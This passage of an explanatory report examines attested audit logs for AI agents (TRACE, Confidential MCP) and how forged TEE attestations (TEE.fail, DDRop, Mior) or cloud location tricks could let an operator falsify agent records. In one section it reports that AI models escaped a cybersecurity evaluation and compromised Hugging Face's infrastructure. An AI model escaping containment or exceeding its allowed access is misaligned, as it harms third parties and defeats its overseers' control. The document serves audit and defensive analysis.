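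To detect this forgery, the auditor needs something that the furniture maker could not have signed, such as the raw attestation report with a hash of the public key in its report data, or a result signed by an independent verifier that identifies the same key. The v0.1 example contains neither. It includes a verifier's verdict and web address without a separate signature from that verifier, and the measurement without the report it came from.

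An operator can supply the missing evidence alongside the record. EAR, the format TRACE adopts for a verifier's results, lets the verifier sign them. Siddique says anyone can check a Confidential MCP record offline against the chip manufacturer's root certificate. This check requires the raw report.

Even then, the auditor has to find the key in that report. AgenTrust's account of the startup procedure says the digest in the report data covers the code, rules and configuration, but doesn't mention the public key. It describes the key as bound to the TEE but doesn't explain how. The report data field on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX holds 64 bytes, enough for that digest and a hash of the key at 32 bytes each. If the report covered only the code, rules and configuration, the furniture maker could run an approved gateway to get a genuine report, then attach it to records signed on its laptop.

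The project's checking command also lets the user specify a trusted key. If the auditor gets that key from the furniture maker without checking it against a report, a valid signature shows only that someone signed the record with a key the furniture maker chose.

### "No callback to the issuer"

According to the PyPI page for TRACE, each field "is independently verifiable" and requires no callback to the issuer. At the June launch, OPAQUE (2026) promised a receipt that an auditor could check without trusting OPAQUE or the company operating the AI.

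An auditor can check some parts of a TRACE record without contacting whoever issued it. With the raw attestation report, the manufacturer's certificates and a reference value, she can check the software and the signing key. If she also has a copy of the rules that she approved beforehand, she can check the policy hash.

But she can't learn from the v0.1 record whether the agent paid 4,000 or 6,000 euros. She needs the tool calls for that, and the furniture maker probably has the only complete copy. She also can't repeat the verifier's check using only its verdict, which is the weakness of the passport model. "No callback" therefore applies more to checking the signature than to auditing the payment. A complete audit file would contain the Trust Record, the raw report, the certificates, the rules and the tool calls, and copies of the calls would be held outside the company from the start.

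OPAQUE also has a commercial interest in the verifier's role. Siddique proposes that the software for producing evidence stay open, while the authority that vouches for the evidence at scale would be a business, like the companies that issue website certificates. He acknowledges that this could concentrate power again and that the largest implementer may shape the format to suit itself. Including the raw report in every audit file would reduce both risks, because a reader who distrusted one authority could take the same evidence to another.

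### What the tool transcript leaves out

In v0.1, the tool transcript consists of a hash and a count. Suppose the gateway runs in advisory mode and allows the three payments from earlier, of 4,000, 780 and 9,000 euros. The record then contains:

```
tool_transcript:  hash = sha256 of the three calls
                  call_count = 3
```

If the furniture maker gives the auditor only the first two calls, neither the count nor the hash will match the signed record, so she can detect a truncation that an ordinary hash chain would miss. If the furniture maker has lost or deleted all three calls, the auditor can't reconstruct them from the hash, so she knows that the agent made three calls but not whom it paid.

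Version 0.2 adds an entry for each call, with the name of the tool, the sensitivity of the data and the gateway's decision. It leaves out the arguments to protect private information, so the entries for the 4,000 and 9,000 euro payments could differ only in the decision. An entry can still be enough for the auditor to check the cap without seeing the amount. If she has read the rules, the gateway was in enforcing mode and worked correctly, and the entry reads "allow", then the order that reached the gateway was for no more than 5,000 euros.

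She would need the full calls to investigate anything the rules didn't cover, such as a payment under the cap to the wrong account. Birkholz and colleagues' conversation format could hold those calls, along with the reasoning that TRACE doesn't record. The transcript's hash would reveal any later changes to them. The two projects would first have to agree on exactly which bytes to hash.

A whole session can also go missing, because the v0.1 example, like the proofs of Jin and colleagues, has no sequence number and no link to an earlier record. In AgenTrust's sample request, the caller names the session. A furniture maker that controls the orchestrator could put the 9,000 euro payment in a separate session and show the auditor only the claims from the other sessions. Claims from Confidential MCP also include the start, end and length of the gateway's hash chain. If one chain continued across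 sessions, the auditor could look for a break between claims.

An outside register would help if the gateway submitted each claim promptly and the auditor could list every entry for the furniture maker's agents. TRACE has a field for such an entry, but in July Siddique described this part of Confidential MCP as still in development.

The MCP version released on 28 July 2026 complicates matters further by removing sessions from the protocol. Without sessions, a company can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them. If it ran several gateways this way, each would have its own key and chain, and no single gateway would see all the agent's calls. Siddique argues that evidence should therefore accompany each call. Confidential MCP can already issue a claim for each call, which requires one more signature, but by default it issues one claim per session.

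### A weights hash that the gateway can't compute

The v0.1 example names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic doesn't publish those weights, and customers use the model over a network, so neither the furniture maker's software nor its auditor can compute the hash. The software would have to copy it from a settings file or a statement by the provider. The TEE would sign this copied value the same way it signs a measured one.

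Confidential MCP has even less information about the model because its gateway handles tool calls but not the orchestrator's requests to the model. The gateway therefore couldn't detect a switch to another model. To support the field's value, Anthropic would have to measure the weights inside its own TEE and sign evidence linking them to each response.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is easier to check. Measured software can hash the weights file, as in Bicakci's design, and the auditor can compare the result with a hash of the published weights. But v0.1 uses the same field for both cases, so the auditor has to find out how the value got there before relying on it.

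### Downloads and deployments

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library from PyPI in its first ten weeks, which SC Media's *Linux Foundation to govern TRACE specification for AI agent security* describes as "significant adoption". A download count doesn't show how many organisations use the software, because developers often set up automated tests that reinstall every library on each run. One such system running 200 times a day could add 14,000 downloads in ten weeks, so ten could account for the whole total.

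The count also doesn't distinguish someone trying the library on a laptop from a company producing hardware-backed records of real payments. In June OPAQUE said its commercial platform was in "active engagements" with financial institutions and software companies, but it didn't name any of them or say how many used TRACE in production. Better evidence of deployment would be a named operator, the number of records it produces on real TEEs and an outside auditor who relies on those records.

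### The Hugging Face incident

OPAQUE also cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an argument for TRACE. In its August announcement, OPAQUE (2026) says that OpenAI models found an unexpected way out of a cybersecurity evaluation, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards, and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. OPAQUE rightly concludes that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did, but attested records would have filled only part of that gap. If the models' tool calls had passed through an attested gateway, Hugging Face could have checked which rules the gateway had loaded and which calls it had approved without relying on OpenAI's account. The records would have missed any traffic that bypassed the gateway, and an unexpected way out may well do that. If the gateway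 had approved a call to run a program, its record would have shown the approval but not what the program then did to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own logs are better evidence of that. The gateway might have blocked some calls, but only if someone had written rules against them. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for better confinement and independent network logs than for TRACE.

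## Forged attestations: TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior

All the designs described above assume that if genuine hardware signed a report, the software named in the report is the software that ran. Since autumn 2025, researchers have shown that this assumption can fail on current server processors from Intel and AMD. Some stole a key used to authenticate reports and could then sign any report. Others got genuine hardware to sign a false measurement without stealing a key.

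Either method would let the furniture maker run the orchestrator that records 6,000 euros as 4,000 while the auditor receives a valid report for the approved orchestrator. A stolen key also puts old records in doubt, because its holder can sign a report about last year even after the machine is gone. A false measurement has to come from a running machine, so it affects only the records that machine produces during the attack.

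### WireTap and TEE.fail: stolen keys

On servers, Intel and AMD encrypt a TEE's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory chips can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it, and can sometimes work out a secret from the repetitions. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from the older SGX on desktop processors. Intel accepted it to protect more memory.

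WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit this weakness with an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. WireTap works on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on newer servers with DDR5. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the WireTap setup costs about $1,000 and lets an attacker's output pass for a genuine enclave's. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000.

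On Intel processors, TEE.fail undermines the certificates themselves. Reports from SGX and TDX both depend on a chain of signatures like this:

```
Intel's root certificate
  → certification key of one machine
    → attestation key
      → attestation report
```

Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's label for a platform with current security updates. They could then use the key to certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report, even on a computer with no TEE. A verifier who checks the certificate chain finds nothing wrong, because Intel issued the certificate for the stolen key.

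On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's signing keys, not AMD's attestation key. The keys came from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked even with AMD's ciphertext hiding switched on, because that feature stops host software from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from monitoring the memory bus. Confidential MCP also signs action records with an application's key, so stealing that key could do as much damage to a log as stealing the attestation key.

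The attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Without breaking into a GPU, Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection. The GPU's evidence relies on the CPU's, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Bicakci's grant-scoring design would therefore have the same problem, since an agency that could forge the CPU's report could claim any hash for the model's weights.

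The closest parallel to the case of a dishonest furniture maker is Chuang and colleagues' test of BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that handles millions of dollars each month. BuilderNet uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the operators who assemble blocks of transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

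Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek notes that the companies responded to the WireTap attack in the same way. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware stays in use. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

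### DDRop: a false measurement from Intel TDX

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there. Old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used this gap to make protected virtual machines continue with outdated data.

The attacker needs one brief visit to install an interposer and must also control the host's software, including its BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The rest of the attack happens in software. The parts for one interposer cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten, not counting development or assembly. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the interposer's board designs and firmware.

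In the test that matters most for logs, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of legitimate software. Intel's trusted firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This worked in both TDX's default memory-integrity mode and its stronger optional one. The researchers could also read another customer's virtual machine, but only in the default mode.

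The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks on DDR5 memory, including TEE.fail, could only observe the memory. DDRop also interferes with AMD's virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged attestation reports only for Intel. On older AMD servers with DDR4 memory, however, the 2025 attack Battering RAM falsified attestation with a device that, according to Keysight, cost under $50.

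A nonce doesn't protect against DDRop. The auditor could send a new one, the altered orchestrator would put it in the report data, and genuine hardware would sign it along with the approved measurement.

De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed the attack to Intel and AMD before publishing it. The attack requires physical access, so it falls under the exclusion both companies had already stated in their responses to TEE.fail.

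### Mior: a false measurement without physical access

SEV-SNP keeps a table recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. This table prevents the hypervisor from altering a protected virtual machine. Mior, by researchers at ETH Zurich, makes the processor finish starting up with part of the table uninitialised. This breaks the virtual machine's isolation from its host.

An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The attacker doesn't have to open the server or physically touch its memory, and *Mior* (2026), the researchers' summary, calls the attack "software-only". The researchers changed the BIOS for their tests, which is consistent with AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP because that model treats the BIOS as untrusted.

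The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the researchers read and changed the memory of a confidential virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers used only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable, but didn't test them because they couldn't change the BIOS on those machines.

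To address Mior, AMD lists new firmware dated 12 August 2026 for its security processor, the part of the chip that signs attestation reports. It plans to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Operators have to get the BIOS update from their server makers and install it.

Mior is the latest in a series of similar attacks. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack that corrupted the same table, also forged attestation values. Fabricked followed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports. AMD's fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw.

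Some attacks leave the measurement correct by changing only what it doesn't cover. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite work by Takekoshi and others in which a malicious host inserts code into a virtual machine's kernel through start-up tables that the launch measurement omits. The report is genuine and accurate about what was measured, but the auditor can't conclude that only the approved code ran.

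### Skyfall reads data but forges nothing

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall in the same week as Mior. Skyfall lets a malicious hypervisor recover data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor. Their summary, *SKYFALL*, lists stolen virtual-machine state, decrypted processor updates and protected system memory among the results, but not forged attestation reports.

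A read-only attack could still threaten a log. In one test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine after changing its kernel to pause while the processor was using the key. They say a real attacker could reach the same point by running the machine step by step. An orchestrator's signing key might be exposed in the same way, because the processor uses it to sign each record, but the researchers haven't shown this.

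| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | What the attacker could forge | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Secrecy of memory (Intel SGX) | Physical access, about $1,000 of equipment | SGX reports | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Secrecy of memory (Intel and AMD) | Physical access and control of the host, under $1,000 of equipment | Any SGX or TDX report, and through it NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigations |
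| DDRop, September 2026 | Freshness of memory (Intel and AMD) | One brief visit and control of the host, $159 in parts | The measurement in a TDX report | Disclosed in advance; both vendors already exclude physical attacks |
| Mior, 2026 | Isolation from the host (AMD) | Control of hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device; no physical access | The measurement in a SEV-SNP report | Firmware fixes from August to December 2026 |
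| Skyfall, November 2026 | Secrecy of data inside the processor (AMD) | Control of the hypervisor | Nothing shown; it reads data | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

### The operator is missing from the threat model

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent servers from companies they don't trust. In its slides on SEV-SNP attestation, AMD trusts the cloud provider only to keep the virtual machine available, and assumes the provider might misconfigure the platform or start the software incorrectly. The virtual machine's owner checks the attestation report and decides whether to hand over any secrets.

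In an audit, the auditor makes the decision that AMD assigns to the owner, and the furniture maker, which owns the virtual machine, is the party under suspicion. If the furniture maker also owns the server, it controls the hypervisor, the BIOS and physical access to the machine. It then doesn't need to slip into a data centre, tamper with a delivery or use legal compulsion, as the insider described by De Meulemeester and colleagues does.

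Chuang and colleagues likewise note that vendors build server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many projects adopt TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Protecting an agent log on the operator's own hardware is one such use. The vendors may be right that an attack is out of scope for their product, but the auditor still has no protection against the operator she is checking.

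AMD sometimes releases updates for attacks outside its published threat model. It declined to fix the attack described in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which requires access to the motherboard, because the attack is outside that model. The physical attack described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* is also outside the model, but AMD released updates for it as an extra layer of defence. An auditor therefore has to look up what AMD did about each attack instead of relying on the threat model.

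### What a stolen key permits

Suppose the furniture maker runs its agent on its own Intel server and wants to hide record 814, the record of the agent's payment of 9,000 euros to an unknown account on 7 October. In November, the company extracts the server's certification key with equipment like the kind Chuang and colleagues used.

The furniture maker writes a new record 814 showing 500 euros to the courier and recalculates the hashes that follow. It creates a new record-signing key and signs the whole log again with it. It then uses the stolen key to produce a report that contains the approved orchestrator's measurement and, in the report data, a hash of the new public key. It can write any date into the records.

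In December the auditor runs her checks. The signatures are valid, the chain is intact, the certificates lead back to Intel and the measurement matches the one she computed from source code. Even so, the log on its own no longer supports any of the six claims about a record listed at the beginning. The bank statement still shows 9,000 euros, because attacking the furniture maker's server doesn't change the bank's records.

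With the stolen key, the furniture maker could also sign reports for servers that never existed or for an orchestrator it never installed. It could remove the interposer after extracting the key, so an inspection of the machine in December might find nothing.

An old nonce gives little protection if the furniture maker has the only copy. The furniture maker can put the October nonce in its forged report, and the report will match its records. If an independent verifier has kept its own copy of the nonce and the original report, the furniture maker would have to change those too.

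### How far an earlier anchor limits back-dating

Anchoring a record, which means submitting its hash to a transparency log soon after the action, sets the latest date the record could have been created. If an independent log received the hash a39b on 7 October, the record with that hash existed by then, even if someone steals a key later.

In the example above, the forged record for 500 euros has a new hash, say 7c05. The auditor looks up the hash that the transparency log received for record 814 and finds a39b. The furniture maker can't produce an entry for 7c05 dated October, because the stolen Intel key gives it no control over the log. To do that, the furniture maker would also need the log's signing key or the help of whoever runs the log.

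The protection this gives depends on what the operator submits and how often. If it submits one hash every midnight, a thief who gets the key in the afternoon can still rewrite that day's records. If the entries have no record numbers, the furniture maker could submit two versions of record 814 in October and reveal whichever suited it in December. The log should accept only one hash for each record number, or require each new entry to extend the one before. The operator also needs to anchor the attestation report, or at least its hash, so that nobody can attach a different report later.

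Anchoring the report helps especially when one attested key signs many records. If the log received the orchestrator's public key on 1 October, a forged report naming a new key will conflict with that entry, so the furniture maker would also have to steal the original record-signing key. If it stole only that key, as in the AMD test by Chuang and colleagues, it could sign new records under the old report but couldn't replace the anchored records.

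| What the operator has | What it can fabricate | Effect of prompt anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen certification or attestation key | Reports for any software, with any stated date | Stops replacement of earlier records, but not new false ones |
| A stolen record-signing key | Records that verify under a genuine report | The same |
| A false measurement on a running machine | Records from altered software that appear approved | None, because the record is false when the log receives it |

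The last row shows the main limitation. If DDRop or Mior were in place on 6 October, the altered orchestrator would write 4,000 instead of 6,000 and submit the hash immediately.

An anchor therefore protects an old record from a break only if the operator couldn't already exploit the break when the record was made. The date the break became public is an imperfect guide to whether they could. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first half of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. Anyone else who had found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime. A small company is unlikely to have found it, so an auditor might reasonably give more weight to the company's records if they were anchored before the break became public. She would have less reason to do this if the operator were a large technology company with its own hardware researchers.

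### Firmware versions and archived records

An attestation report also contains a TCB version, a set of numbers identifying the releases of firmware and microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) that the TEE depends on. When a vendor fixes a flaw, it can publish the lowest safe version, and verifiers can then reject reports with older versions, including archived reports.

AMD's bulletin on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), gives such minimum values. For the EPYC 9005 series, the security firmware must be version 5 or later. AMD released that fix on 26 November 2025 but didn't publish the bulletin until 14 April 2026. Mior's test processor is in the same series, so an auditor could sort records from such a machine as follows.

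| Date of record | Firmware version in report | Could the host have forged the report? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4 | Yes, with Fabricked or Mior |
| January 2026 | 4 | Yes, with either, although the operator could have installed the Fabricked fix |
| January 2026 | 5 | Not with Fabricked, but possibly with Mior |
| After the operator installs the Mior fix | A version that includes it | Not with either |

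It would be unfair to count the first row against an honest operator, which couldn't have installed a fix that AMD hadn't released. The auditor shouldn't treat the record as false, but it has lost the hardware evidence that the approved software wrote it, so she has to treat it like an ordinary signed log and rely more on anchors and the bank statement. The second row might count against the operator, because the operator chose to run old firmware after a fix was available.

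Reassessing a record this way requires the raw report, because a verdict of "affirming" doesn't show which firmware version the machine ran. The version number alone may not be enough. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, about an earlier attack, explains that separate status information shows a virtual machine whether the host has the fix, so an archive should keep that information too.

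Requiring a higher TCB version doesn't protect against TEE.fail because no version fixes it. Chuang and colleagues took their key from an up-to-date machine. If the furniture maker owns an affected server, that server's reports from before and after October 2025 have the same weakness.

### Why a newer key can sign for an older version

Newer AMD processors derive a different attestation key for each firmware version, so old firmware can't sign reports as a newer version. Older AMD processors used one fixed key, so an attacker could install vulnerable firmware, extract the key and sign reports for any version.

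AMD's newer method starts with a secret root seed in each chip and hashes it repeatedly. Shen and Qin describe the procedure, which for one layer of firmware is roughly this:

```
seed for version 255   = root seed
seed for version v − 1 = Hash( seed for version v )
```

On the EPYC 7003 series, AMD's minimum for Fabricked is version 29. Anyone with the seed for version 29 can hash it once to get the seed for version 28, but someone who steals the version 28 seed can't reverse the hash to get the one for version 29. A verifier who requires version 29 is therefore safe from a thief who has only the older seed.

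AMD intended this, because it lets a machine on newer firmware prove what an older version could prove. But unlike SGX-Log's keys, AMD's seeds can be used to derive earlier ones, so a thief with today's seed can sign reports that appear to come from last year's firmware. A log archive therefore can't treat an old version number as evidence that a report is old.

An attacker who gets the root seed can sign for every version. Shen and Qin extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They assumed the attacker controls the host and can change its stored firmware, as a server's owner normally can. Their attack builds on a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, in code that AMD can't change after making the chip.

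AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since the attack depends on that earlier flaw. But SEV-SNP users could tolerate the earlier flaw because the version scheme let them check the report and refuse a machine on old firmware. An attacker with the root seed can run old firmware and still produce a report for the newest version, which passes the check. An auditor who receives a log from a Milan server controlled by the operator should give its attestation reports little weight, whatever version they contain.

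Shen and Qin suggest two kinds of repair for future chips. The chips could better protect the stored seed against changes, and they could use keys that depend on the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Such keys would give malicious firmware a different key from the genuine firmware, but newer firmware could no longer attest for older versions.

A firmware version check can also become outdated. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found that a cloud provider could mislead a third party into believing that a virtual machine was running on up-to-date firmware. The paper proposes changes that would reveal when a provider moves a virtual machine to a vulnerable host. A log that relies on a single attestation report from start-up would be exposed to such a move, since thousands of records might be written before the next report.

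### Guarded data centres and the cost of an attack

Defenders of TEEs can reply that these attacks are much harder outside a laboratory. A large cloud provider has guards, cameras and staff records, and a customer who rents a virtual machine can't get near the memory. To use TEE.fail or DDRop, the furniture maker would need an accomplice inside the building. Since TEE.fail was disclosed, some projects have started asking for proof that a machine is in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places.

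This is a good reply for rented machines, and it also helps against Mior. An ordinary cloud customer doesn't control the provider's hypervisor or BIOS, so it can't use Mior to falsify its own log. The provider could, and guards wouldn't stop it because the attack doesn't require anyone to enter the building. An auditor has to rely on firmware fixes to prevent this, and on the provider having no reason to help one customer hide a payment.

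The argument about cost is weaker than it looks when a company has its own server room. Without attestation, the furniture maker could falsify its log by changing one line of code. Attestation forces it to obtain special equipment and find someone with unusual skills, which would deter most people who wanted to hide an occasional payment. But the equipment costs less than a single hidden payment of 9,000 euros, and one stolen key can sign any number of records. The published designs for DDRop should also reduce the skill required, though assembling and using the device would still take some. If the company wants its auditor to rely on attestation, renting the machine from someone else would help more than buying a more secure one.

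## Whose hardware and which machine: cloud attestation and relayed evidence

Renting a machine makes the furniture maker's attestation reports more credible only if the auditor can confirm that the company rented one. Suppose the company tells her that its agent runs on Google Cloud, but the agent really runs on an Intel server in the workshop, whose certification key the company has extracted. An Intel report covers the processor, its firmware version and the software it loaded, but not its location. Unless the auditor finds out who owns the processor, she can't tell the workshop's forged reports from a data centre's genuine ones.

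In June 2026, an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, compared how three large clouds handle this in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Google's current documents show the comparison is already out of date on one important point.

### Google Cloud with Intel TDX

On Google's TDX machines, the report is signed with a key authenticated by Intel's certificates. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the TDX module puts a hash of the firmware in one register and records the rest of the startup chain in others. Customers can add measurements of their own programs to another register. If the furniture maker doesn't, the report may cover its operating system but not its orchestrator.

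Google supplies the firmware and signs its expected hash, which a verifier can download and compare with the report. According to the June survey, Google publishes the firmware binary but not its source code. An auditor can therefore confirm that the machine started with the firmware Google intended, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. Google also publishes no signed reference values for the start-up tables that Takekoshi and others exploited.

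Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* states that someone who controls the hypervisor still can't forge a report, because dedicated hardware holds the measurements. Mior is a counterexample on AMD processors if the attacker also controls the BIOS. On Google's AMD SEV-SNP machines, the hardware measures only the launch, and a virtual TPM that Google manages records everything after it.

The survey's most serious criticism concerned location. Its author could start Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement and get a report that looked exactly like one from Google. Google has since added two checks, which it describes in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*:

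1. The verifier reads the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) from the Intel certificate that comes with the report, and looks it up in Google's public register of host machines. Intel defines the PPID as a unique number for a processor or platform, which firmware updates don't change.
2. The verifier hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number, and compares the result with a field in the report:

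```
MR_OWNER = SHA-384( instance number, project number, zone )
```

The workshop server fails the first check because Intel's certificate for the extracted key contains that server's own PPID. Flashbots, a company that builds TEE services for Ethereum, has added Google's checks to its verification software.

The sample register entry in Google's guide contains only a zone and the time when Google last issued the host's attestation certificates, and Google doesn't describe any signature on it. An auditor who fetches the entry from Google herself has good evidence, but anyone could have typed the copy in the furniture maker's files. She should look up the entry while the record is new and keep her own copy, since Google may not list a retired host years later.

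Confidential Space, Google's managed service for containers, instead uses a verifier that issues tokens signed by Google. The security firm NCC Group (2025) tested the service and reviewed its launcher's source code, but the review doesn't cover ordinary confidential virtual machines.

### Azure's paravisor and virtual TPM

Azure puts a layer of Microsoft software, called a paravisor, between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. According to the June survey, Intel's hardware measures the paravisor instead of the customer's system. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM, whose registers record how the customer's system started. An auditor receives one statement backed by Intel's certificates and another backed by Microsoft's, and uses the report data to check that they belong together.

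The auditor also has to trust the paravisor, because a faulty one could record the wrong hash for the orchestrator and both signatures would still verify. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but the survey found no reproducible build that connects the code to the measurement in a report, so she can't tell from the code what Azure is running.

Azure provides evidence of location, because Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's key and the workshop server has no such certificate. Microsoft also runs a verifier that checks the evidence and issues tokens. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) call such mechanisms partial signals and consider them sufficient when the verifier has a contract with the cloud. In an audit, the auditor usually has no such contract, though the furniture maker does.

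### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro report depends only on AWS's certificates. It covers the whole image, including the orchestrator, so the auditor can compare it with an image she built herself. She can't do the same for the hypervisor that measures the image and signs the report. The workshop server can't produce a Nitro report, because only AWS can sign one.

The survey describes Nitro as having no memory encryption and no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. The first claim is too broad, because enclaive, a confidential computing vendor, reports that AWS encrypts all memory on the AMD servers it examined. That encryption does not prevent the hypervisor from accessing the memory, though, so anyone relying on Nitro still has to trust AWS.

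| | Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Azure | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A key that Intel certifies | An Intel-certified key for the paravisor, a Microsoft-certified key for the customer's system | AWS |
| What the report covers | Google's firmware, the startup chain and any programs the customer adds | The paravisor, then the customer's startup through the virtual TPM | The whole image |
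| What an auditor can inspect | The firmware binary, without its source | The paravisor's source, without a link to the running copy | The image, but not the hypervisor |
| Evidence of location | The host's entry in Google's register | Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM | AWS's signature |

An auditor who trusts the furniture maker's cloud but not the furniture maker itself gets the simplest evidence from AWS, because one signature covers both the software and the location. If she also distrusts the cloud, none of the three is enough.

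### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Google's register covers only Google's machines. Intel has proposed a general format, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), that any hosting company could use. Three Intel engineers specify it in an Internet-Draft of July 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026). In plain words, an endorsement reads like this:

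```
platform:   7d3e...
owner:      cloud.example
valid:      2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031
signed by:  cloud.example
```

The platform's owner or a company acting for it, not Intel, signs an endorsement containing the platform's Platform Instance Identity (PIID). The attestation evidence also contains a PIID. If the two PIIDs match, the verifier adds the owner's name to its result.

Because the signer and the owner can be different companies, the furniture maker could sign an endorsement stating that its workshop server belongs to cloud.example. Bronk and colleagues require the verifier to report the owner's name exactly as written and recommend that it report the signer too. The auditor has to obtain the cloud's genuine certificate separately and check that the signature leads back to it, because the name alone is not evidence of who owns the server.

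An endorsement also states who owns a machine but not where it is. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that a dishonest data centre could move an endorsed machine out of the building, and the machine would keep passing verification until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. The format doesn't support revoking individual endorsements, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset when a machine changes owners, which gives it a new PIID and makes its old endorsements useless.

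According to the June survey, Intel had not yet released the tools, but Bronk and colleagues now list open-source programs for creating and checking endorsements. The survey's author knew of no equivalent for AMD. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation issue endorsements that would work across different kinds of TEE.

### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "proof of cloud" for any cryptographic proof that a protected workload runs on a known provider's hardware. POE is one example. Another is Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek, Mahhouk and others set out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

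DCEA guards against evidence combined from two machines. For example, the furniture maker might combine a TDX report from its workshop with a TPM report from a small machine it rents. The TDX registers and the provider's virtual TPM both record parts of the same startup, and the verifier compares them. The protected machine's evidence also contains a hash of the TPM's attestation key, so a report from another TPM doesn't match. On servers that customers rent whole, DCEA uses a further Intel feature to check the hypervisor, a step that POE leaves out, but installation is more complicated as a result.

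The verifier can also send challenges at the same moment and time the answers, because forwarding a challenge to a distant machine takes longer. This works poorly over short distances. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a detour to a workshop 500 km away adds about 5 milliseconds. A detour to one 20 km away adds only 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in response times could hide.

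An alliance of mostly blockchain companies, which also calls itself Proof of Cloud, sends people to check that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. This helps when a provider won't sign anything, but it is slow. In December 2025, alliance member zkVerify (2025) described checks that included random challenges and live verification of TDX reports, and announced that "a sixth machine" would follow. According to the June survey, the alliance's planned register still had no public search interface. A visit also shows only where a machine was that day, and continuous monitoring is still only planned.

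### Using several vendors and clouds

The furniture maker could use three providers instead of choosing one to trust. The program that compares each payment with the cap could run on TDX at Google, on an AMD machine at Azure and in a Nitro enclave, and the bank would pay only if all three copies had signed the order. The copies should run only the comparison, not the model, because a model might propose different payments on different hardware.

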